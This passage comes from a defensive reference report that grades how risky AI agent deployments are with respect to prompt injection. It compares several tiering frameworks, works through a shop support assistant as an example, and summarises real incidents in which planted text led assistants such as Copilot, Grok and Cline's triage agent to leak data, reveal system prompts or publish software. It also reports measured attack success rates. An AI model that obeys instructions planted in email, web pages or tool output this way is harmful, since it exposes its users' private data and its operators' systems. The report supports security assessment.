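Part of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomy". NVIDIA means that the model decides what to do next, and AWS means that nobody has to approve what it does. Suppose a program drafts and sends an apology to everyone who complains, always following the same steps. It is level 1 for NVIDIA but scope 3 for AWS. An agent that plans freely but must ask before every change is level 3 for NVIDIA and, by AWS's test, scope 2.

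NVIDIA seems right that letting an agent plan freely adds little prompt injection risk if it has no dangerous tools. Letting it call tools without human approval is more serious, but only if one of those tools is dangerous, because the approver may be the last person who can stop a hijacked call. A reviewer should therefore establish what the agent can access before asking how independently it acts.

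### Scores and consequences

With ARC, Liu and colleagues try to cover all of an agent's risks in one score. They rate twelve features from 1 to 3, including autonomy, memory, the sensitivity of the data, the routes by which data can leave, and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, because they think no number of low scores should offset one serious danger. They also calculate an average, which they say helps separate low risk from medium.

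Under these rules, however, the average never changes the tier. An agent is in tier 1 only if every score is 1, which makes the average 1. If no score is above 2, an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one 2, which already puts the agent in tier 2. Apart from a separate adjustment for autonomy, the tier is therefore the highest of the twelve scores, $T = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{12})$.

This makes high grades common. Liu and colleagues grade seven typical agents and put four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the bottom. One of the four is a decision-support tool that only gives advice, and it is in the top tier solely because such tools may handle regulated data. Liu and colleagues recognise that critics may find this too restrictive, but argue that flagging a danger early gives developers time to build in safeguards.

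More seriously for this report, none of the twelve features is exposure to untrusted input. An agent that reads confidential files could get the same scores as an otherwise identical agent that also reads strangers' email. Taking the highest score also misses dangerous combinations. An agent with confidential data and several ways to send it out might score 2 for each and stay in the middle tier, even if it also read untrusted input and so had the whole lethal trifecta.

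*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a different framework, also abbreviated ARC, which comes partly from Singapore's government technology agency. An organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, then sets its own thresholds for which risks to address. The framework doesn't assign tiers. In a worked example, 10 of the 38 risks that apply to a hypothetical online research agent pass the thresholds. One is prompt injection from malicious websites, rated 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* doesn't assign a tier either. It uses seven yes-or-no questions about an agent's defences, such as whether the agent keeps a record of its actions, to list the defences that need attention.

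Syed and colleagues consider only how bad a failure would be. They class irreversible harm as critical, and give healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems as examples. Significant but recoverable harm is high, as in deploying code or managing financial accounts. Scheduling is moderate, and drafting that a person reviews is low. They warn that safeguards suited to low-tier uses end up in critical ones, often because deployment moves faster than risk assessment. But the field of work is only a rough guide to the harm. A scheduling assistant with access to a whole mailbox can do much more damage than a hospital chatbot that gives visiting hours.

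*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) comes closest to what a reviewer needs because it grades the whole deployment, not just the model. Its five main considerations are what the system can do outside the chat window, what untrusted text it reads, what private data it can reach, whether its actions are irreversible, and whether anyone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. The survey rates a public chatbot without tools as medium priority and an agent with email, a calendar and a browser as high. These ratings are judgements, since the survey's risk formula lists its inputs without specifying how to combine them. The survey finds the risk most urgent when a system combines untrusted content, private data and external actions, which is close to Meta's Rule of Two.

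### A four-tier working scale

The scale below combines the Rule of Two with approval and consequences. It is this reference's own summary of published ideas, not a standard, and nobody has tested how well it predicts losses. As before, A is untrusted input, B is private data or sensitive systems, and C is the power to change state or communicate externally.

| Tier | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
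| 1 | At most one of A, B and C | A public chatbot that answers from help pages |
| 2 | Two of the three | An assistant that reads all the user's mail but can't send data out or change anything |
| 3 | All three, and someone approves or software reliably checks every consequential action | The same assistant, able to send a message once the user approves it |
| 4 | All three, and the agent acts alone | The same assistant, sending replies by itself |

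If the worst action is irreversible or affects many people, the deployment moves up one tier, to a maximum of 4.

The working scale, unlike Meta's labels, counts C even when a person must confirm the agent's actions, because the agent still has the tool. A reviewer can decide which actions are consequential by using NVIDIA's description of sensitive actions, which covers anything that needs the user's delegated authority, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and anything that changes the physical world.

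A deployment can also qualify for Tier 3 through a reliable software check, such as one that refuses to pay any account the finance department hasn't registered. A second model that reviews the first one's actions should not count as a reliable check, because it is a probabilistic control. Meta is researching whether such oversight agents could eventually fill this role, but for now it prefers ordinary software limits and human approval.

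The worst action is the most harmful thing that one successful attack or mistake could do, regardless of how many people use the system. A coding agent that reads only trusted material but can delete a company's production data has B and C, which would normally make it Tier 2. If the company couldn't restore the data, the agent moves to Tier 3, because it could make a ruinous mistake without an attacker. When a Tier 3 agent moves up to Tier 4, the designer should plan as though approval might fail.

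The choice of model does not affect the tier. A model that resists more attacks lowers the chance of harm, but an attacker who gets through can do just as much with the tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly argue that a jailbreak that usually works on an isolated chatbot may matter less than an injection that seldom works on an agent with access to company email and documents.

The scale also doesn't account for harmful text. A public chatbot is Tier 1 even if a user can jailbreak it into writing a fraudulent letter. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rate such a chatbot higher, partly because they include abuse by its many users.

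A team of agents needs a single tier, and a reviewer should set it by grading the team as if it were one agent. Liu and colleagues would instead give the team the highest tier of any agent in it, but this can be too lenient. In Alhindi's invoice team, no single agent broke the Rule of Two, but the team as a whole did.

### A shop's support assistant

Suppose a shop puts a support assistant on its website, open to anyone without logging in, and gradually gives it more to do.

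At first, the assistant answers questions from public help pages. One model searches the pages and another writes the answer, always in that order. The customers are anonymous, so the assistant takes untrusted input (A), but it can't reach anything private or change anything. It belongs in Tier 1 because an attacker could get it to write nonsense, but only the attacker would see the reply.

Next, the shop lets the assistant look up orders, which adds B. The tier now depends on which orders the tool can look up, and a list of tool names wouldn't show that. If the tool accepts any order number the model supplies, a stranger may be able to get the assistant to reveal other customers' names and addresses. He doesn't need an email tool, because the assistant replies directly to him. A reply should count as external communication whenever it can carry data to someone not entitled to it. With an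 unrestricted lookup tool, the assistant therefore has all three properties, and nobody checks its replies, so it is Tier 4.

The shop can avoid this by using ordinary software to select which order to open. The customer types an order number and postcode into a form, and the tool returns only that order, whatever the model outputs. The reply can then contain only what someone with those details may see. The assistant has A and B and is Tier 2, provided the chat window can't load images from outside addresses.

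In the third stage, the assistant proposes refunds and a clerk approves each one. The assistant now has all three properties, but a person checks the consequential action, so it is Tier 3. One wrongly approved refund costs the shop no more than the price of an order, so there is no reason to move it up. The clerk needs to see the order record itself, because a hijacked assistant could write a convincing summary of a claim that the record contradicts. This is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask whether the approver sees a faithful preview of the action.

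Finally, the shop lets the assistant plan its own steps and issue refunds and send emails by itself, which puts it in Tier 4. The shop can't recall a sent email, and an assistant that can write to any address could send fraudulent messages to many customers in the shop's name. Either fact would raise the assistant by a tier, but Tier 4 is already the highest.

| Stage | Properties | Working tier | NVIDIA level | AWS scope |
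|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from help pages | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks up only the order the customer has identified | A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Looks up any order | A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Proposes refunds for a clerk to approve | A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Issues refunds and emails alone | A, B, C | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The biggest difference is in the third row. AWS puts both versions of the order lookup in scope 1 because neither can change anything. This illustrates Huang's complaint that "no agency" understates what a read-only agent can do. AWS recommends strict limits on what a scope 1 agent can access, but the scope number doesn't reflect whether the shop has followed that advice.

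NVIDIA's level rises at the second stage because the model now decides whether to look up an order, and it would rise even if the orders were public. Adding refunds doesn't change the level. It rises to 3 at the last stage because the assistant now plans its own steps. If the shop had kept the old sequence and only removed the clerk, NVIDIA's level would have stayed at 2 while the working tier rose from 3 to 4.

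The final assistant is in AWS's scope 3 because a customer's message starts each task. It would be in scope 4 if it noticed lost parcels and issued refunds without anyone asking. The lower scope offers little reassurance here because the person who starts the task may be the attacker, rather than a colleague as in AWS's calendar example.

ARC would not settle which tier to assign. Liu and colleagues place customer-facing question-and-answer assistants in their middle tier, but their rubric gives any public-facing system the top score for the scale of possible harm, which should put it in the top tier. The final assistant fits two of their categories. They put customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently in the top tier and agents that make payments in the middle one. They also gave the payment agent the lowest score for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for agents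 that only read or advise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a tool can send email than on whether an agent's "decision scope" is 1 or 2.

### When to grade again

A grade can become outdated when the deployment changes. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. Four kinds of change should always prompt a new grade, because each can add a property or increase the harm of the worst action the deployment can take.

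| Change | Example in the shop | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The order-lookup assistant gets a parcel-tracking tool that can also redirect deliveries | Adds C, so Tier 2 becomes Tier 4 unless someone approves or software reliably checks each redirection |
| New data source | The help search starts to include customer reviews | One planted review could mislead many customers, so Tier 1 becomes Tier 2 |
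| New memory | The order-lookup assistant keeps notes between conversations | It could reveal one customer's details to another, so Tier 2 becomes Tier 4 |
| New audience | The shop opens to the public an assistant that only staff could use, with access to all orders and refunds | Adds A, so Tier 2 becomes Tier 4 |

The parcel-tracking tool is the easiest to overlook, since its name suggests that it only reads data. A supplier may also add a function to a tool the shop has already approved, so the review has to cover updates too.

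Relaxing an approval rule calls for a new grade too, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the shop starts approving refunds under £20 automatically. By AWS's test, the assistant moves to scope 3 as soon as one refund goes through without human approval. It also becomes Tier 4 on the working scale, unless software can reliably check those refunds. The £20 limit caps the loss from a single refund, but an attacker who finds a claim that works can repeat it.

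Replacing the model leaves the tier unchanged, but the shop can no longer rely on its earlier test results.

Some organisations plan these changes in advance. AWS advises starting in scope 1 or 2 and moving up as confidence and security controls mature. Huang's sample timetable starts with closely supervised reading and reaches independent reading and writing after 18 to 24 months. A year of correct refund proposals is good evidence that the assistant handles ordinary claims well, but much weaker evidence that it can resist attack, because perhaps nobody has tried to attack it. Removing the clerk also gives attackers more reason to try.

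## What has happened to deployed systems

The seven public cases below involve prompt injection on real products. In five, security researchers were demonstrating a flaw. In another, a cloud supplier targeted its own customers' agents. In the remaining case, from February 2026, an unknown attacker exploited a flaw in the coding tool Cline. The owners don't publish risk tiers, so the tiers in the table are based on what each system could read and do. None of the seven is clearly Tier 2.

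| System | Tier | Who acted | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's public chat page, 2026 | 1 | Researchers | Forbidden text and the system prompt, in a test |
| An assistant connected to WhatsApp, 2025 | 3 | Researchers | None outside the test |
| Coding agents using Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | 3 or 4 | The supplier | None known |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | 4 | Researchers | None known |
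| Grok, 2026 | 4 | Researchers | None known outside the test |
| Copilot Personal, 2026 | 4 | Researchers | None known outside the test |
| Cline's agent for sorting bug reports, 2026 | 4 | An unknown attacker | A publishing credential, then unrequested software on developers' machines |

### A public chatbot

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) is mainly about xAI's chatbot Grok, but the security company also tried its technique on the public chat page of Google's Gemini. The only untrusted text was the researchers' own prompt. Gemini could run code in a sandbox, but nothing in the test gave it access to anyone else's data. The researchers got Gemini to write several paragraphs on building an incendiary weapon, which it normally refuses to do, and to reveal its system prompt.

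Google does not accept jailbreaks under its vulnerability disclosure programme, so Adversa AI did not report this one. The technique worked much less often in August than in June, but Adversa AI can't tell whether Google changed its filters, its model or both.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security software, found that extracting the system prompt was the most common goal in the attacks it reviewed from late 2025. The prompt can reveal an assistant's tools and rules. Operators should therefore assume that attackers will read it, and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

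The working scale leaves out harms like the weapon instructions. Criminals also jailbreak their own tools. Check Point Research describes a breach of the Mexican government in which the attacker disabled a coding agent's safeguards and then used the agent. Grading the government's own AI systems would not have revealed this risk, because the attacker supplied the agent.

### An assistant connected to WhatsApp

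Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated an attack on an assistant that could read and send a user's WhatsApp messages. The user had also installed an MCP server from an untrusted supplier. The untrusted input was that server's tool description, which caused the assistant to send the user's message history to a number the attacker controlled.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) explains why asking the user for approval did not help. The assistant never had to call the malicious tool. It used the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, and appeared to be sending an ordinary message. The setup is Tier 3 if the user confirms each message and Tier 4 if one approval covers them all. Even at Tier 3, confirmation helps only if it shows the real recipient and the whole message.

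The user could stop this attack by removing the untrusted server. But *WhatsApp MCP exploited* (Dhanave, 2025) describes a second route, also found by Invariant Labs, that needed only an ordinary incoming message. Anyone who could message the user could attempt it, and there was no suspicious tool to remove. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, June 2026) reported a similar demonstration by the security company SafeBreach, in which a WhatsApp notification was enough to make Gemini on an Android phone leak data. Invariant Labs' demonstration required an unusual set of tools, but SafeBreach's affected a mainstream assistant.

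### A supplier that gave instructions to its customers' agents

The untrusted text can also come from a company the operator pays. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer was using a coding agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to return text addressed to the agent. The text included requests for the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

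A coding agent on a developer's machine can usually find and send all of this. The developer supplied none of it, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent such responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop returning them as prompts and to use countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

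The developer had confirmed that the server's certificate was valid. As The Hacker News points out, a valid certificate shows where a response came from but not whether its instructions are safe to follow. A reviewer who marks a tool's results as trusted because the supplier is reputable would have missed this case.

### Copilot and Grok

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an outsider could extract data from it by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.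 Microsoft changed the service on its own servers in May 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025).

This use of Copilot was Tier 4, because it could communicate externally and nobody approved its answers. An answer could contain a web address with private data written into it, a kind of leak that Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, had already seen in a dozen products. A list of Copilot's tools might have suggested Tier 2, because it read private material and answered questions. Microsoft had a classifier for hostile instructions and a filter that removed links, but the attack got past both. A reviewer who had treated the link filter as removing property C would have placed Copilot two tiers too low.

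Grok had less private data to leak. In Adversa AI's main demonstration, the untrusted text was on a web page that the user asked Grok to summarise. Grok could see the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and earlier prompts in the conversation. It sent these to the researchers by opening a web address, without a warning or a request for confirmation. The earlier prompts could still be sensitive, for instance if the user had asked about an illness. Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026 and received an acknowledgement but no date for a fix. The attack still worked on 19 August.

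The third case, *CoSnitch* (2026) by the data security company Varonis, concerns Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The untrusted text was in a link to Copilot's genuine website. If a signed-in user clicked the link, Copilot treated the text as the user's own request. It could then read any accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and send out what it found. In a test, Varonis retrieved an email containing a password.

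If a link can fill in the user's request to an agent, as in this case, anyone who can send the user a link can write to the agent as the user. Training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over a web page's would not help, because the hostile text arrives as part of the user's request.

Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked Copilot to summarize it. The instructions would remain until the user deleted them, even after a change of password or device. United Nations University notes that they could suppress information or make a genuine security warning look harmless. An operator who responds to an attack by resetting passwords should therefore also inspect the assistant's memory.

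Microsoft learned of the flaws in December 2025 and released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) places the problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, but United Nations University confirms that this attack affected only Copilot Personal. Varonis also found a separate flaw in the business product in 2026, so this kind of problem continued after the EchoLeak fix.

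Vendors were slow to fix these flaws. EchoLeak took about four months to fix and the flaw in Copilot Personal about eight, while Grok was still leaking 11 weeks after xAI heard about the problem. A company that uses another firm's assistant can't patch the assistant, but it can disconnect the mailbox. Varonis advises connecting only the services people use.

### The attack on Cline

The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and that the agent could run shell commands and edit files. No one had to approve its actions, and it ran in the system that held the project's credentials. It was therefore a Tier 4 agent, even though its job was only to sort reports.

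The attacker obtained a credential for publishing Cline on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. On 17 February 2026, he used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant with extensive default powers described in an earlier section. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the version was available for about eight hours. Cline then withdrew it, released a clean version and revoked the stolen credential.

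Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the release contained no malicious code. That limits the harm to the developers, but they hadn't asked for an agent that can run commands on their machines. Whoever held the credential could have published malware instead. The case should therefore be rated above "low severity", a label that *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, objects to.

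The security researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness first. He tested it only on a copy of Cline's project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database, and disclosed it on 9 February. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days later. But the independent investigation concluded that the attacker had found and used Khan's demonstration before he published his account of the weakness. Cline therefore had less than eight days to prevent the theft. Criminals can reuse a researcher's test with little extra work, so the absence of known victims in the other cases is only mildly reassuring.

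### How common real attacks are

The best measurements come from the public web, where anyone can look for planted instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and articles on the subject, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

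Few of these injections involved theft. Some had more than one aim, so the figures below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
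| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make a system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments and posts. Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found therefore reflect disputes between website owners and the operators of AI systems that copy or summarise their pages. The injections were also weak, with compliance peaking at 8% in tests on 13 models.

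Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could amount to a small number of pages.

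Both searches relied on known phrases and would miss attacks worded differently. Neither covered private email, so neither would have found the email in the EchoLeak demonstration. An attacker who wants one company's files has little reason to post instructions where a web crawler will find them. The results are good evidence that an agent browsing ordinary websites will seldom meet a serious attack, but much weaker evidence about the risk to an agent that reads a company's incoming mail.

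Check Point's July 2026 report plots the median detection rate for each month, based on prompts its own products inspect. The rate for long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1%, while the rate for short ones was broadly stable. Check Point Research says indirect prompt injection is "on the rise", because long texts are more typical of documents and web pages that an agent has fetched. It inferred this from the length of the texts, since the detector didn't identify who wrote them.

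This is a vendor's count, and a detection means only that the vendor's software flagged something. The model may have ignored the text, or the text may have been harmless. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200 will report a rate of 0.5% even when there are no attackers. Google's first searches turned up mostly harmless material, including research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

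Check Point says companies were also adopting agents whose prompts include more outside content during this period, which could have raised the detection rate even if attackers had planted nothing new. The increase is reasonable evidence that more suspicious text is reaching the models Check Point monitors, but it can't show how many attacks succeeded or what anyone lost.

Some of the best-documented prompt injection in real use comes from legitimate businesses trying to influence recommendations. Check Point's report cites Microsoft's discovery of 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links that planted a note in the user's assistant with instructions to treat the company as a trusted source. The companies' customers may never notice. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to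 attack agents.

Incident databases can't settle the question either, because they may record a demonstration as an attack. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, links Grok's use directly to harm and lists passwords among the stolen data. Adversa AI didn't report any victims or stolen passwords. The entry may mistakenly include details from the Copilot case, which Ars Technica covered in the same article.

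### Whether the cases support the tiers

The cases fit the order of the tiers. The Tier 1 attack produced only text, while attacks on higher tiers reached message histories, a mailbox and a software release. But this pattern is partly true by definition, since the tiers depend on what a system can access, and an attacker can't use access that the system doesn't have. A proper test would compare actual losses, and only the Cline case includes an actual loss.

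The Tier 4 cases also vary widely in severity. Grok exposed one conversation and a few personal details, Copilot Personal could expose years of email, and Cline's agent put everyone who installed the program at risk. An organisation with several Tier 4 systems will need to decide which to fix first by comparing the worst action each could take.

Four of the seven cases are clearly Tier 4, but this doesn't mean attackers prefer such systems. Researchers look where the access is greatest, because stealing someone's email is a more impressive demonstration than getting a chatbot to say something rude. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Disclosure rules add to the bias, because flaws in a company's plain chatbots are less likely to become public if it doesn't accept jailbreak reports.

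Finding out whether higher tiers suffer more attacks would require knowing how many systems are in each tier and how many attacks each receives, including failed ones. Nobody seems to have published these figures. An operator can start by recording all attempts against each of its own systems.

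## Measuring how often prompt injection succeeds

Most figures for how often prompt injection works come from tests in which researchers deliberately attack a model and count the successes. The figures vary widely, even for a single model. In September 2026, Anthropic published success rates for its model Claude Opus 5 ranging from 0.18% to 90.93%. Both of those rates came from tests without safeguards designed to stop prompt injection, but the tests used different attackers and gave the model different tasks. Anyone using such a figure therefore needs to know which attacker and task it covers.

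### What a success rate counts

Researchers test an agent in scenarios, each with a user's task, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful action the attacker wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, includes a test with 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, and the per-attempt success rate was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All the successes came in one scenario, so the per-scenario rate (the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked) was 1 in 14, or 7%.

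A third measure is the chance that at least one of the first $k$ attempts at a scenario succeeds. When $k=1$, this equals the per-attempt rate, and it rises towards the per-scenario rate as $k$ grows.

The per-attempt rate suits a hostile web page that many agents each read once. Someone who can email the same assistant every day gets many tries, so the rate of success within $k$ attempts is a better measure of their chances. The per-scenario rate helps a designer judge whether a persistent attacker could succeed at all.

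Measured success also depends on whether the attacker can learn from failure. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), the AI developer Reflection tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with one fixed attack template. Its own model, Beam, did what the attacker wanted in 3.1% of 949 episodes in one test and 3.6% of 560 in another. The security company Gray Swan then attacked Beam with Shade, an automated tool that searches for successful attacks and makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts still rarely succeeded, but Shade found at least one successful attack in most scenarios. The fixed template alone would have made Beam look much safer against a persistent attacker than it is.

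No attack succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the 11 models, in either fixed test, but its true attack success rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. No successes in 949 episodes is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the limit could be higher because every episode used the same template.

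A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent uses its tools too poorly to do what the attacker wants. In two tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the attacker in only 1.2% and 4.6% of episodes, but without an attack it completed just 61% of users' tasks in one test and 22% in the other.

Finally, a success rate may describe the model alone or the model with other software around it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios with a product's extra protections switched on. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. The results below are for models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, though rival developers may have had some running.

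### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan collected attacks through a public competition it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. They planted text in places such as emails, code files and web pages. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

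In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it, so the published rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Ordinary software checked the action, and another model judged the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and gave no sign of it in about 53% of those, which produces its published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply gave no sign in only about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a company worried about deleted files, because it loses the files whether or not the agent reports deleting them.

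The gap between models also depends on the measure. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attempts against Opus 4.5. But attackers broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, less than a threefold difference. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

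Gray Swan later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Some failed on the model they had originally beaten, so a single trial can't settle whether an attack works. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models transferred best to others. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the least robust, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can't test attacks on a company's agent could therefore develop one on a robust public model and have a good chance that it works on an agent with a less robust model.

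### The benchmark built from the attacks

Gray Swan repeats the competition with new scenarios and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's July results had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
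| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. The comparison may favor the other models, because the Claude models ran without extra safeguards while the others ran on their public services, which might have included some.

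These rates are much higher than they would be for a random sample of attacks, because Gray Swan had already discarded the attacks that failed. Opus 4.5's rate, for example, was 0.5% in the competition, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported 4.7% for a single attempt on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

The benchmark also changes. By September it had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic reported that the attack success rate within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% in July to 4.8% for Opus 5, and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. In the later test, Anthropic's filters for cyber and biological misuse sent some requests to the older Opus 4.8, but that seems to have made little difference on this benchmark. The new scenarios and attacks are the more likely cause. A buyer who compared one model's July figure with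 another's September figure could easily choose the wrong model.

The newer Fable 5.1 did best in September, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs, so five more would have doubled it. Anthropic has since replaced this model too. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. Fable 5.2 could be more or less resistant than Fable 5.1, and only testing it can show which.

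### Coding, computer use and browsing

Averages across a benchmark hide large differences between kinds of work. In July, Anthropic also published separate results for three settings. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken, for models that reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
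| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |

Results can be compared within a column, because the models faced the same test, but not across columns. Shade made 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario, while the browser test used attacks by professional human testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

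A more capable model can be more vulnerable to prompt injection. In the browser tests, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable than Mythos 5 in computer use, so it isn't more robust in every setting. VentureBeat reported a larger difference between settings for the earlier Opus 4.6. In coding, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, while in computer use 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

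Dziemian and colleagues compared their competition results with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak ($r=-0.31$) and could easily have arisen by chance with 13 models. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test but had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which also fits the browser results.

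Whether the model reasons before acting can also affect how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the model to think. In the corrected September results, computer-use attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore be running a configuration that nobody has tested.

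The largest change in September came from a better attacker, a new version of Shade that Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Gray Swan ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
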